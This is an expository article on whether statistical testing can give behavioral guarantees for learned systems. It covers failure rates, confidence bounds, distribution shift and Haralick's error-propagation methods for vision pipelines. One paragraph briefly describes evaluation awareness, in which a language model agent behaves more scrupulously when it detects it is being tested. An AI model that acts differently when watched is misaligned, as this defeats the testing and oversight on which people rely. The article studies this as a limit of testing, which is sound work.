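# Can statistical performance characterization give usable behavioral guarantees for learned systems?

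## What would a statistical guarantee of behavior say?

A statistical guarantee of behavior is a statement that a specified failure of a system occurs at no more than a given rate, in a specified population of inputs, with a given confidence. Engineers look for such guarantees when they cannot prove a system correct, as with neural networks that find pedestrians in camera images and language models that write software and carry out tasks on computers. Suppose the maker of a pedestrian detector for cars says the detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000. A buyer can do little with this figure until the maker explains what counts as a miss, which pedestrians the figure covers, whether 1 in 10,000 is a measured rate or an upper limit, and how strongly the evidence supports it.

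### Failure, population, bound and confidence

A car's camera may take 30 images a second, so a person waiting at a crossing appears in dozens of them. The detector may find that person in most images and lose them in a few, and whether that counts as a miss depends on the definition. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) sets requirements for a self-driving car. The detector must identify every pedestrian on the crossing or within a meter of it when the car is 50 meters away, which is roughly the distance the car needs to stop comfortably from 60 kilometers an hour. It may lose a pedestrian in no more than 1 frame in 5, and it must place each one within 50 centimeters of the true position. Changing any of these numbers would change the miss rate of the same detector on the same street.

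The unit of counting matters as much, because a failure rate per image can differ greatly from a failure rate per taxi operation. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, describes an aircraft system that detects No Entry signs during taxiing. Its neural network may miss the sign in 1 image out of 10, yet the component as a whole must fail in fewer than 2 taxi operations out of 10,000. Both can hold because the component looks at 12 images and confirms a sign when the network has found it in at least 6. The calculation assumes that a miss in one image doesn't make a miss in the next more likely, which is a strong assumption for successive images of the same sign.

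A detector that reported a pedestrian in every corner of every image would never miss anyone, but it would keep the car from ever moving, so engineers state two error rates. The *misdetection rate* is the share of real targets that a detector misses. If it misses 3 of 1,000 pedestrians, the rate is 0.3%. The *false alarm rate* is the share of non-targets that it reports as targets. If it mistakes 20 of 1,000 lampposts for people, the rate is 2%. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example for the British standards body BSI, limits both kinds of error for stop signs. The detector must find the sign in 95% of the frames in which one stands within 80 meters on the planned path, and a separate clause limits reports of signs that are not there. The 95% is derived from the number of missed signs per 1,000 miles that a safety analysis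 found tolerable.

A statistical guarantee would also specify the population of inputs it covers. The *input distribution* is the set of probabilities with which different inputs occur in a test or in use. On a school street, for example, children make up a far larger share of pedestrians at eight in the morning than at midnight. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows how much measured accuracy depends on this distribution, using a program that recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. The same program has a correctly measured accuracy of 94% on 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures, and 86% on the opposite mix. At the actual ratio of cats to dogs in Germany, about 4 to 3, its accuracy is 90.7%.

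Much the same ambiguity affects the scores of language models. Developers usually test these models on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates accuracy on those questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Some pairs of models differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population, according to *New Report*, a summary of the work by NIST, the US standards institute.

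The population is also limited to an *operating envelope*, the range of conditions within which a stated performance holds. (Transport engineers call this an operational design domain.) For the crossing detector of Gauerhof and colleagues, the envelope is UK roads in daylight, in variable weather. The input distribution specifies how often each condition within the envelope occurs.

A *point estimate* is the rate measured in a test, and it depends partly on chance. A detector whose true miss rate is 2 in 10,000, twice what its maker promised, would still have about a one in seven chance of missing no one in a test on 10,000 randomly chosen pedestrians. An *upper confidence bound* allows for this. The tester computes it from the results using a procedure that, over many repetitions of the test, gives a figure below the true rate at most, say, 5% of the time. The tester then has 95% confidence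 in the bound. The 95% describes how reliable the procedure is, not the probability that this particular detector is good. Sample-size formulas give the number of trials needed for a low bound.

People do confuse the two figures. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes an example argument that a system is acceptable because its estimated risk score of 0.18 is below the organization's threshold of 0.25. The paper lists confidence bounds among the tools for such arguments, but the example doesn't use one, and the conclusion does not follow without it. If the score were a failure rate based on nine failures in 50 trials, the 95% upper bound would be about 0.29, and the system would not pass. With 90 failures in 500 trials, the rate would still be 0.18, but the bound would be about 0.21, so the system would pass.

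With its gaps filled, the maker's claim might be that, on UK urban roads in daylight, with the same mix of pedestrians as in last year's traffic, the detector misses at most 1 in 10,000 pedestrians standing on or within a meter of a crossing when the car is 50 meters away. The maker would have 95% confidence in that upper limit. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) want a public authority to set the acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs before testing starts. The developer then computes an upper bound on the system's failure rate, and the system passes only if that bound is no higher than the authority's rate. This order is sensible because a developer who can choose the threshold and the population after testing can nearly always find a pair that the system satisfies.

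### Averages, subgroups and worst cases

Even the full version of the claim is about an average, which can hide a much higher miss rate for one group of pedestrians. Suppose 1 in 200 pedestrians at these crossings uses a wheelchair, and the detector misses 1 in 100 wheelchair users and nobody else. Its overall miss rate is then 1 in 20,000, well within the promised rate.

Training makes such patterns likely, because a procedure that minimizes total errors can usually reduce them most by getting the common cases right. Gauerhof and colleagues measured a log-average miss rate (a miss rate averaged over several levels of false alarms) for an experimental detector. It was about 8% for fully visible pedestrians 100 to 200 pixels tall and 62% for pedestrians 50 to 75 pixels tall who were more than three-quarters hidden. A subgroup guarantee sets a separate ceiling for each group. It is stronger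 than a guarantee about the average but harder to establish, because the tester must identify the groups beforehand and have enough examples of each.

A worst-case guarantee is stronger still. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compares it formally with an average guarantee. Let X be the set of all situations a robot or car might meet. The worst-case claim is that the system is safe in every x in X. The average claim is that E[f(x)] < θ, where f(x) is 1 if the system fails in situation x and 0 if it does not, E is the average over situations weighted by how often they occur, and θ is a threshold set in advance. A single failing situation refutes the worst-case claim, even if it barely changes the average.

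He and colleagues argue that proof over every situation is impractical for complex systems in open surroundings, and that engineers should prove the average claim instead. They have a strong case on feasibility, but the average claim gives up some protection. The worst-case claim needs no input distribution, so it holds however often each situation occurs, and it covers an opponent who searches for the one input that fails. An average over ordinary traffic does not protect against such an opponent. Levy and Perl acknowledge this limit and say that their certificate covers random disturbances but excludes deliberate attack.

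### Why the code does not settle the matter

We sample a learned system's behavior instead of just reading the program because the behavior comes from examples, not from written rules for things like what a pedestrian looks like. The designers write down a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure changes those numbers until the function's outputs match the examples as well as possible. A programmer can usually trace a fault in conventional software to particular lines and correct them, but as Wiesbrock points out, engineers cannot do this with a network that has mistaken a cat for a dog.

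*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) treats a learned component's training examples as its specification, which is always incomplete because no set of examples can contain every possible input. Language models, which learn from very large bodies of text, have the same problem with a far wider range of inputs, as do agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a web browser. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), as quoted in Computer Weekly, describes the behavior of general-purpose models as often hard to predict, even for their developers.

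A trained detector is nevertheless deterministic in the ordinary case: the same image always produces the same output. So what is the failure probability a probability of? Pai's answer is that the chance lies in which inputs arrive. In slightly simplified notation,

P(failure) = Σ w(x) · P(x),

where the sum runs over all possible inputs x, P(x) is the probability that x occurs, and w(x) is 1 if the network's output for x is wrong and 0 if it is right. The failure probability is the combined weight of the failing inputs. (A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so for it w(x) is itself a probability between 0 and 1.) It follows that the failure probability can rise or fall while the network stays exactly as it was.

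A *performance characterization* is fuller than a guarantee, which gives one upper bound for one population. It describes how errors in a component's output depend on its inputs, their imperfections and the component's settings. An example is a set of curves of miss rate against fog density, one for each alarm threshold. The term comes from computer vision, where *Performance Characterization in Computer Vision* (Haralick, 1992) set out a protocol for producing such descriptions. The protocol starts from a *perturbation model*, a probability model of how imperfect data arise from ideal data, such as a clean image plus random sensor noise. It relies on *error propagation*, the stage-by-stage calculation of errors at a component's output from the errors at its input, as when an edge finder's mistakes pass into the line fitter that follows.

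### When use differs from the test

*Distribution shift* is any difference between testing and use in the distribution of inputs or in the correct answers. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system that is trained on data from patients at a university hospital and then used in a hospital for military veterans.

Under *covariate shift*, the frequencies of inputs change, but the probability of each outcome given an input stays the same. For example, the car may move to a town with more cyclists, where a picture of a cyclist still shows a cyclist. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives a more extreme example, in which a classifier learns from photographs of cats and dogs and then meets only cartoons. Under *conditional shift*, the probabilities of outcomes given the same input change. This would happen to a program that predicts from an image whether a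 waiting person will step into the road, if it were used in a city where people step out sooner. In the notation of *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025), covariate shift changes only P(X), the distribution of inputs, while conditional shift changes P(Y | X), the distribution of outcomes given an input. New images from the town are enough to show that cyclists have become more common, but finding out that people step out sooner also requires a record of what they did.

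Many modern methods start from a *calibration set*, which is a set of labeled examples held back from training and used to set a threshold or estimate an error rate. For example, engineers might use 2,000 labeled street scenes to choose the score at which the detector reports a pedestrian. These methods usually assume *exchangeability*, meaning that calibration and future examples could be reordered without changing their joint probability. This assumption holds when all the examples are drawn at random from one archive of images, but fails when the calibration images are from July and the detector is then used through the winter.

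A language model's behavior in tests may also differ from its behavior in use because the model recognizes that it is being tested. This ability is called *evaluation awareness*. For example, an agent that detects from implausible account names that a bank is fictitious may handle the money more scrupulously than it would handle a real customer's.

### What makes a guarantee usable

A guarantee is useful for deciding whether to deploy a system only if its bound is low enough to matter, someone can check its assumptions, and it still holds once the system is deployed. A guarantee can be valid without meeting all three conditions.

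How low a failure rate must be depends on the harm a failure would cause and on the number of occasions for one. He and colleagues cite thresholds of one failure in a billion flight hours for aircraft and one in 10,000 items for robots that handle objects. The pedestrian detector's miss rate of 1 in 10,000 matches the threshold for robots. But at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 cars, each meeting 100 pedestrians a day at crossings, would miss ten people a day. Whether the public could tolerate this depends on what else in the car would catch the error.

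Some assumptions are easier to check than others. The method that Levy and Perl use assumes that certain scores in the calculation follow a normal distribution, and a standard statistical test can show that they do not. It also assumes that the sampled images represent the road, which is much harder to establish. Other assumptions cannot be checked until the system is in service. Engineers can measure how well a detector of unfamiliar objects performs on the examples they have collected, but as the National Academies observe, nobody can test in advance whether those examples resemble the unfamiliar objects the system will encounter.

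A deployed system's guarantee must stay valid through ordinary changes in conditions, or someone must notice when it no longer applies. Levy and Perl call for a new certificate whenever the system or its range of inputs changes materially, and for a monitor that puts the vehicle into a safe state when conditions leave the certified range. That monitor may itself be a learned component with its own error rate. A developer can make a low bound easier to reach by narrowing the certified range, for instance to dry roads at noon, but the car will then leave that range more often and depend more on the monitor.

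## How did vision researchers calculate the errors of a pipeline?

A vision program of the early 1990s was usually a chain of small algorithms. An edge finder marked the pixels where brightness changed sharply, a linker joined neighboring edge pixels into curves, and later steps fitted lines to the curves or matched them with models of known objects. Engineers had little information for predicting how often the whole chain would fail. Haralick complained in 1992 that researchers published algorithms to show that a task could be done, without describing how performance declined as the images got worse. He and several colleagues at the University of Washington set out to describe this decline for individual steps and to calculate the errors of the chain from those descriptions.

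### The 1992 protocol

Haralick's protocol starts with a model of ideal images, because measuring an error requires a correct answer. Suppose a factory camera must locate rectangular metal plates. An ideal image might show a sharp, evenly bright rectangle on a dark background. Any sound algorithm should locate that rectangle exactly, so experimenters learn little from ideal images alone. The perturbation model adds imperfections, such as random changes in each pixel's brightness and dirt that hides part of the outline. A *criterion function* measures the algorithm's error, for example as the distance in millimeters between the computed and true centers of the plate.

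The experimenter then sorts everything that can vary into four groups.

| Group | Example for the metal plates | What the experimenter does |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities to estimate | Position and angle of the plate | Sample them and average over them |
| Nuisance variables | Direction of the light | Sample them and average over them |
| Perturbation parameters | Noise level, share of the outline under dirt | Vary them step by step and report each result |
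| Tuning constants | Brightness change that counts as an edge | Vary them step by step and report each result |

The finished characterization is a graph, table or formula that gives the expected error for each combination of perturbation parameters and tuning constants. An engineer could use it to find how much noise it takes to push the plate finder's average error above a millimeter, and which edge threshold works best at that noise level.

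Haralick has the experimenter sample the quantities to be estimated and the nuisance variables, such as the direction of light, uniformly over their permissible ranges. The resulting average error gives every direction of light equal weight. The error rate will be different in a factory where the lamp stays at a difficult angle, so a guarantee for that factory requires a new average that weights each condition by how often it occurs there.

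The last part of the protocol is a *data analysis plan*. Each trial produces a record of the settings and the error, and the plan specifies how to condense thousands of these records into something an engineer can use. It might include a test of whether contrast and noise affect the error only through their ratio, in which case one curve can replace a separate curve for each noise level. If theory predicts the error, the plan also covers how to compare the predicted and observed values. If the algorithm has to meet a requirement, the plan specifies a statistical test and the number of images it needs. Haralick had worked out an acceptance test for this purpose in 1989.

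*A Methodology for Quantitative Performance Evaluation of Detection Algorithms* (Kanungo, Jaisimha and colleagues, 1995) tested two line detectors. Each had to decide whether an image contained a vertical edge at its center, despite random noise and a distracting pattern of stripes. Both used the same edge finder. One passed the edge pixels to a program that groups them into lines, and the other used a Hough transform, in which each edge pixel votes for the lines it could lie on. Moving the decision threshold trades misdetections against false alarms, so the researchers adjusted it until the two rates were equal. They then found the edge contrast at which this common error rate was 25%, a summary measure they borrowed from research on human vision.

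The grouping detector needed a contrast of about 6% of the mean brightness when the stripes were more than 5 degrees away from the direction of the edge, and 23% when they were parallel to it. The Hough detector did about as badly as the grouping detector with parallel stripes, and worse than it with the others. These figures are only modestly precise. For one setting, Kanungo and colleagues show results from 50 images with the edge and 50 without, so an error rate of 25% is uncertain by roughly 8 percentage points either way. But the jump from 6% to 23% is far too large to be chance, and users can learn from it which scenes to avoid.

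### Gross errors and self-reported reliability

Haralick's perturbation models include two kinds of noise. Small noise slightly changes every data unit (a pixel, an edge point or a line). *Replacement noise* affects only a few units, but gives them values unrelated to the true ones. It arises when one object hides part of another, or when a linker joins pieces of two different outlines.

Small noise and replacement noise can affect the same algorithm very differently. Suppose a program averages ten measurements of a plate 100 millimeters long. If each measurement is off by about 0.1 millimeters at random, the average is off by about 0.03. If the noise instead replaces one measurement with 200 millimeters, the average is off by 10. The median, the middle value of the ten, would barely change. Haralick observed that algorithms which work almost perfectly under small noise often fail under replacement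 noise. He expected the characterization of a complete system to describe mainly how much replacement noise it could tolerate.

Haralick also wanted an algorithm to report when its result is unreliable. A result is reliable if the data meet the algorithm's requirements and the error is below the user's tolerance. The true error is unknown when the algorithm runs, so it has to estimate reliability from the estimated noise, the predicted uncertainty of its output and the numerical stability of the calculation. This check has its own error rates. Haralick counts a misdetection when the algorithm reports an unreliable result as reliable, and a false alarm when it rejects a reliable one.

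Suppose the plate finder produces 1,000 results. It accepts 900, of which 9 are bad, and rejects 100, of which 60 are good. Only 1% of the accepted results are bad, but the misdetection rate is 18%, because the program accepted 9 of the 49 bad results. The false alarm rate is about 6%, because it rejected 60 of the 951 good results. A stricter threshold would accept fewer bad results but send more good plates to a human inspector. A program could reach almost any accuracy on the results it accepts by rejecting nearly everything, so a buyer also needs to know the share it rejects.

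### From noisy pixels to broken boundaries

The kind of error changes from one step of a pipeline to the next. An edge finder receives pixels with noisy brightness and produces a map with missing, spurious and displaced edge pixels. A linker turns that map into curves with breaks in them, and a noise level per pixel cannot describe those breaks. *Random Perturbation Models and Performance Characterization in Computer Vision* (Ramesh and Haralick, 1992) works out how each kind of error produces the next for edge finding, linking and gap filling. The full derivation is in *Random perturbation models for boundary extraction sequence* (Ramesh and Haralick, 1997).

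A typical edge finder computes the *gradient*, the rate at which brightness changes, around each pixel and reports an edge if the gradient exceeds a threshold. Noise makes the computed gradient vary. In *Efficient facet edge detection and quantitative performance evaluation*, Ji and Haralick (2002) point out that a larger variance usually raises both the misdetection and false alarm rates, and they calculate this variance from the weights the edge finder uses to combine neighboring pixels. Suppose, for example, that the computed gradient at true edge pixels follows a normal distribution and the threshold lies 2.33 standard deviations below its mean. The edge finder then misses 1% of edge pixels. If the noise doubles, the same threshold lies only 1.17 standard deviations below the mean, and the edge finder misses 12%.

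To see what this does to a boundary, imagine walking along it pixel by pixel. The edge finder detects each pixel with probability p and misses it with probability q = 1 − p. If the pixels are independent, the chance of walking over exactly k detected pixels before the next miss is

P(segment length = k) = pᵏ · q.

Segment lengths follow a geometric distribution, and gap lengths follow the same formula with p and q exchanged. Ramesh and Haralick replaced both with exponential distributions, the continuous counterpart, which are easier to handle. Segments then average 1/λ1 pixels and gaps 1/λ2 pixels, where λ1 = q/p. If the misdetection rate q is 1%, λ1 is about 0.01 and the average segment is about 100 pixels long.

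The boundary is now an alternating sequence of segments and gaps with independent random lengths, which probability theorists call an alternating renewal process. The average number of breaks in a boundary of length t is

M(t) = [λ1λ2 / (λ1 + λ2)] · [t − (1 − e^(−(λ1+λ2)t)) / (λ1 + λ2)].

The first factor is the number of breaks per pixel on a long boundary, because a segment and a gap together average 1/λ1 + 1/λ2 pixels. The remaining term corrects for the start of the walk. When gaps are much shorter than segments, the formula reduces to M(t) ≈ λ1·t. With λ1 = 0.01, λ2 = 0.5 (an average gap of 2 pixels) and t = 1,000, the approximation gives 10 breaks and the full formula gives 9.8.

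The gap filler closes every gap shorter than a limit L. An exponentially distributed gap exceeds L with probability e^(−λ2·L), so the average number of breaks after filling is

M(t) · e^(−λ2·L).

With L = 4, the filler leaves 13.5% of the gaps open, and the average number of breaks falls from 10 to 1.35. If gaps are twice as long on average (λ2 = 0.25), the number of breaks before filling hardly changes, but 3.7 remain afterward. The share of boundaries with no breaks after filling drops from about 26% to about 3%. The share of missed pixels rises from about 2% to about 4%, but an engineer could not predict from that figure alone how many breaks will remain, because the same 4% could come from many short gaps, which the filler closes, or from fewer long ones, which it leaves open.

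Doubling L to 8 would bring the average back to 1.35 breaks but produce more false lines. Ramesh and Haralick treat false edge pixels as points scattered at random over the image. If there are f of them per pixel of area, the probability that a false edge pixel has another within distance r is 1 − e^(−fπr²). With one false edge pixel per 100 pixels, that probability is 40% for a distance of 4 pixels and 87% for a distance of 8, so a filler that bridges 8 pixels would join many more pairs of false edge pixels. Formulas for both kinds of error let an engineer choose L by calculation. *Automatic Selection of Tuning Parameters for Feature Extraction Sequences* (Ramesh, Haralick and colleagues, 1994) developed a procedure for making such choices automatically.

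### How much rests on independence

The example with λ2 = 0.5 implicitly violates the assumption of independent pixels. If the edge finder misses each pixel independently with a probability of 1%, a gap has only a 1% chance of continuing at each step, so the average gap is 1.01 pixels long. For gaps to average 2 pixels, a miss has to raise the chance of missing the next pixel from 1% to 50%.

If misses were independent, the gap filler would look almost perfect. A gap of four or more pixels would require three more misses in a row after the first, which has a probability of one in a million. With about ten breaks per boundary, the filler would leave about one break per 100,000 boundaries, compared with 1.35 per boundary when misses are clustered. The misdetection rate per pixel differs only by a factor of about two between the two cases.

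Measuring λ2 on real images instead of deriving it from q helps, but the exponential shape is also an assumption, and the average gap length can't show whether it holds. If 90% of gaps average 1 pixel and the other 10%, where a shadow crosses the boundary, average 11 pixels, the overall average is still 2 pixels. With L = 10, the exponential model predicts 0.07 remaining breaks per boundary, while this mixture leaves 0.4, about six times as many.

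Ramesh and Haralick's derivation treats the true brightness gradients along a boundary as independent samples. They concede that this isn't necessarily meaningful, because gradients a few pixels apart are often correlated. They also assume that the probabilities stay the same along the whole boundary, which would be false if a shadow fell over one end. Heath, Sarkar and colleagues (1997) classed Ramesh and Haralick's work as an analytic evaluation, and named simplistic models of signal and noise as a major limitation of such evaluations.

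The validation experiments measured how assuming independence can affect a prediction. The linker joins neighboring edge pixels only if their estimated directions are similar, so its errors depend on how much the difference between two estimates varies. Ramesh and Haralick describe this variation with a precision parameter, which is roughly 1 divided by the variance when angles are measured in radians. For a gradient three times the noise level, the theory predicts a precision of about 225 for the difference between two independent estimates. To test this, they made synthetic 51-by-51-pixel images of blurred edges, added normally distributed noise and ran 1,000 trials. The observed precision was 229 when the two estimates came from separate neighborhoods and 294 when the neighborhoods overlapped, as they do for adjacent pixels.

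The overlapping neighborhoods share most of their pixels, and therefore most of their noise, so the two estimates err in the same direction. The independence assumption was pessimistic here. A linker that tolerates a difference of 10 degrees would wrongly separate about 0.9% of neighboring pairs at a precision of 225, but only 0.3% at 294. However, the shared noise also tends to make the edge finder miss adjacent pixels together, which lengthens gaps and makes the filler perform worse than the independent model predicts. So an engineer cannot rely on the assumption to be pessimistic, even within one short pipeline.

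Ramesh and Haralick tested the formulas for breaks and gap filling with 5,000 simulated trials, and the number of breaks grew in proportion to λ1 as predicted. But the simulation drew segment and gap lengths from the exponential distributions that the theory assumes, so the agreement supports the algebra but is little evidence of whether boundaries in images break up this way. The paper does not report the segment and gap lengths that an edge finder produced on images, and even its image experiments used synthetic edges. Testing the formulas on real scenes would have required photographs with hand-marked boundaries.

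### Propagating covariance

Many steps in a vision pipeline produce numbers, such as the angle of a line or the position of a camera, by finding the values that best fit the data. The natural measure of error in these numbers is a *covariance matrix*, which contains the variance of each number and shows how their errors vary together. Haralick's *Propagating Covariance In Computer Vision* (1996) gave a general formula for calculating the output covariance from the input covariance. The technique was already standard among surveyors who measure from photographs and among statisticians, and he presented it as something vision researchers had overlooked.

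Let X be the ideal data and Θ the correct answer. The step computes its answer by minimizing a smooth function F, for example the sum of squared distances between the edge points and a line. Let g be the gradient of F with respect to the answer. At a minimum g is zero, both for the ideal data with the correct answer and for the noisy data with the computed answer. If the noise ΔX is small, then to a first approximation

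0 ≈ B·ΔX + H·ΔΘ,

where B is the rate at which g changes with the data and H the rate at which it changes with the answer. (H is the matrix of second derivatives of F, known as the Hessian.) Solving for the error in the answer gives ΔΘ ≈ −H⁻¹B·ΔX, and hence

Σ_Θ ≈ H⁻¹ B Σ_X Bᵀ H⁻¹,

where Σ_X is the covariance of the data and Σ_Θ that of the answer. A sharply curved minimum has a large H, so noise in the data moves the answer only a little. A flat minimum lets the answer wander.

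The average of n measurements provides a simple check of the formula. The average is the θ that minimizes F = Σ(xᵢ − θ)², for which H = 2n and every entry of B is −2. If the measurements have independent errors with variance σ², the formula gives a variance of 4nσ²/(2n)² = σ²/n, which is the standard result for an average.

Haralick's main worked example fits a line to edge points that noise has displaced at right angles to it. The variance of the fitted angle is σ², the variance of the displacements, divided by the sum of the points' squared distances from their midpoint along the line. For 100 points one pixel apart, each displaced by about half a pixel, the angle has a standard deviation of about 0.1 degrees. For a fragment of 25 points, it is about 0.8 degrees. The breaks in the boundary model therefore affect later steps, because a linker that leaves a boundary in quarters also makes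 each fitted line much less accurate.

Yi, Haralick and Shapiro (1994), in *Error propagation in machine vision*, did such a calculation for a whole inspection task, measuring the distance between two corners of a part. They started with the position errors of edge pixels and derived the covariance of each fitted line, then the covariance of each corner where two lines cross, and finally the variance of the distance between corners. The variance of a corner's position contains the factor 1/sin²φ, where φ is the angle between the two lines. This factor is 1 for lines at right angles and about 33 for lines that cross at 10 degrees, so the same camera can be much less accurate on a thin wedge than on a square plate. The derivation allows edge points to have different variances, but their errors must be independent and average zero, and the analyst has to know the variances in advance.

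A program can also use Haralick's formula to estimate how reliable its own answer is. It can evaluate B and H at the noisy data and the computed answer, then reject the answer if a predicted variance is too large. To check the software, Haralick proposed running it many times on data with a known correct answer and known noise, and testing whether the answers scatter as the formula predicts. Liu, Kanungo and Haralick (2005), in *On the use of error propagation for statistical validation of computer vision software*, observe that results are often statistically predictable on controlled data that meet all of an algorithm's assumptions. A test on such data can expose a coding mistake or a faulty derivation, but it cannot show that a factory's images meet the assumptions.

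### Where the first-order formula fails

The longer version of Haralick's paper states the conditions for its formula. F must be smooth, and it must equal zero for ideal data with the correct answer. The noise must be small enough for the linear approximation, and H must not be singular or nearly singular. Fitting a straight line to a slightly curved edge violates the requirement that F equal zero, because some points lie off the line even without noise. The formula then describes the scatter due to noise but omits the constant error from fitting the wrong shape.

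A nearly singular H means that the data hardly determine some part of the answer. A program can at least detect this. *SNGR* (2026), a method for robots that build a map while locating themselves in it, checks for covariance matrices that are much larger in one direction than in another. It treats them as a sign that the normal approximation is probably poor and switches to a more computationally intensive calculation for that part of the map.

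Other failures produce a small covariance and no warning. Robots often estimate their movement by aligning two scans of their surroundings with an algorithm called iterative closest point (ICP). It pairs each point in one scan with the nearest point in the other, moves the scan to bring the pairs together, and repeats. A closed-form formula for the covariance of this estimate holds the pairs fixed. *On the Covariance of ICP-based Scan-matching Techniques* (2014) shows that the result can be misleading when a robot moves along a bare wall. As the scan slides along the wall, each point is paired with a new neighbor, so the distances between pairs barely change and the scans give almost no information about the robot's position in that direction. With the pairs fixed, those distances grow quickly, so the formula gives a small covariance that the data do not support.

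Shared errors can also make the calculated covariance far too small. *Invariant EKF Design for Scan Matching-aided Localization* (2015) applied the standard formula to scans from a Kinect, a cheap depth camera, assuming independent noise on every point. The covariance had entries on the order of nanometers, which the paper calls "completely overoptimistic". Averaging over thousands of points reduces independent errors almost to nothing, but does not reduce an error that all the points share. If the errors of 10,000 points have a pairwise correlation of only 0.01, the standard deviation of their average is about ten times what it would be if they were independent.

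Σ_X may have the right structure but the wrong size. If the input variance is four times too small, the first-order formula gives an output variance that is also four times too small. In some methods the estimate itself shifts too. *SteinPnP* (2026) estimates a camera's position and direction from points with known locations, a task that Haralick used as an example. Its noise model depends on the candidate position. If the actual errors are larger than this model predicts, one part of the calculation pulls the estimate toward positions where the predicted errors are larger.

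First-order propagation is still used despite these problems. *MAC-I$^2$* (2026), a system that combines a camera with motion sensors, calculates the uncertainty of the camera's estimated movement from the uncertainty of individual image points. A neural network predicts the uncertainty of each point, but the later steps use a linear approximation much like Haralick's, so if the network underestimated the uncertainty of the points, the system would also underestimate the uncertainty of the movement.

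Haralick acknowledged that covariance propagation does not come near to solving the general problem. It handles small errors in numbers, but the later stages of vision also make structural errors, such as joining two objects into one or missing an object. If a pedestrian detector reports a person 20 centimeters from their true position, a covariance can describe the error. If it reports no person at all, there is no estimated position to attach a covariance to, so an engineer needs a misdetection rate instead.

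## Did the method produce working systems, and what did its critics say?

The method produced working systems, mainly where engineers knew a lot about the scene in advance. Greiffenhagen, Ramesh and colleagues (2000) describe one in *Statistical Modeling and Performance Characterization of a Real-Time Dual Camera Surveillance System*. They built it at Siemens, where Ramesh was by then applying the approach he had developed with Haralick.

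### From pixel noise to zoom

The system used two cameras to monitor a room. An overview camera below the ceiling filmed the whole room reflected in a curved mirror. A second camera, able to pan, tilt and zoom, had to supply a close-up of a person's face for programs such as face recognition. The designers wanted the system to run in real time on a cheap PC, to keep misdetections and false alarms below chosen rates, and to zoom in as far as the uncertainty about the person's position allowed. They assumed that the room's lamps had similar color spectra, that the number of people was limited, and that one person would rarely hide another.

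If the camera zooms in too far, a small error in the estimated position puts the face outside the picture. The designers therefore had to know how large that error was, and they calculated it from the noise in the overview camera's pixels.

To remove the effect of shadows, the program first divides each pixel's red and green values by the pixel's total brightness, S = R + G + B. A shadow that halves all three colors then leaves the result unchanged. But the division magnifies the noise in dark pixels. For a gray pixel, the normalized red value has a standard deviation of about 0.8σ/S, where σ is the noise in each color. If σ is one gray level, this is about 0.0014 for a bright pixel (S = 600) and 0.014 for a dark one (S = 60).

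The program then compares each pixel with a stored picture of the empty room. It squares the color difference and divides it by the variance expected from noise at that pixel, so that the result, d², is comparable across dark and bright areas. If the pixel still shows the empty room, d² roughly follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, so noise alone pushes it above 9.2 about 1% of the time.

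A standing person appears in the mirror as a streak pointing away from the center of the picture, so the program adds up d² along each line outward from the center. On a line of 100 background pixels with independent noise, the sum averages 200 and exceeds 249 in 1% of cases. An engineer who can accept a false alarm on 1% of empty lines would set the threshold at 249.

The misdetection rate was harder to calculate than the false alarm rate, which depends on camera noise that anyone can measure in an empty room. Misdetection depends on how many pixels the person covers, which follows from their height and position, and on how strongly their clothes contrast with the background. People can wear anything, so Greiffenhagen and colleagues had no distribution for the contrast and took the threshold from a table they generated by simulation. The misdetection rate therefore holds only for the simulated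 contrasts, and the system might miss visitors in gray coats on a gray floor much more often.

On each line that passes the threshold, the program looks for the foot position that best separates person from background. The designers had no formula for the variance of this estimate, so they simulated it too. They then used first-order error propagation to carry the variance through the geometry of the room to the camera's pan and tilt angles. For the tilt angle α, leaving out a small term, the result is

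σ²(tan α) ≈ σ_D² · h² / D⁴ + σ_h² / D²,

where D is the distance along the floor from the zoom camera to the person, h is the difference in height between the camera and the center of the head, and σ_D and σ_h are their standard deviations. If the camera is at head height, h is zero and an error in the distance no longer affects the tilt. The formulas thus also told the designers where to put the zoom camera: at average eye level and far from the overview camera.

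The view has to be wide enough for the head plus a margin for error on each side. The margin is the standard deviation multiplied by a factor that depends on how certain the user wants to be that the face is in the picture. The designers chose a probability of 0.99, which gives a factor of 2.58. The largest standard deviation the system predicted for pan error in the tests was 0.017, or about 7 centimeters at a distance of 4 meters. If a head with a radius of 12 centimeters were that far from the camera, the margin would be about 18 centimeters on each side and the view would be 59 centimeters wide. For a probability of 0.999, the view would be 69 centimeters wide, leaving fewer pixels for the face.

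### What the tests confirmed

Greiffenhagen and colleagues checked the formulas against 10,000 simulated samples and then tested the running system at eight marked positions in the room, which differed in distance, lighting and contrast. They ran 100 trials per person at each position and compared the variance of the resulting camera angles with the variance that the system had predicted. They give these figures for one person:

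| Position | Tilt, predicted | Tilt, observed | Pan, predicted | Pan, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.10 | 2.05 | 28.9 | 25.9 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.04 | 26.1 | 24.1 |
| 3 | 1.57 | 1.60 | 21.3 | 19.5 |
| 4 | 1.40 | 1.34 | 17.9 | 15.1 |
| 5 | 1.35 | 1.36 | 15.3 | 14.9 |
| 6 | 1.31 | 1.32 | 15.2 | 15.0 |
| 7 | 1.31 | 1.40 | 18.4 | 18.1 |
| 8 | 1.32 | 1.31 | 20.1 | 19.3 |

(The units are 10⁻⁵, for the variance of the tangent of the tilt angle and the sine of the pan angle.)

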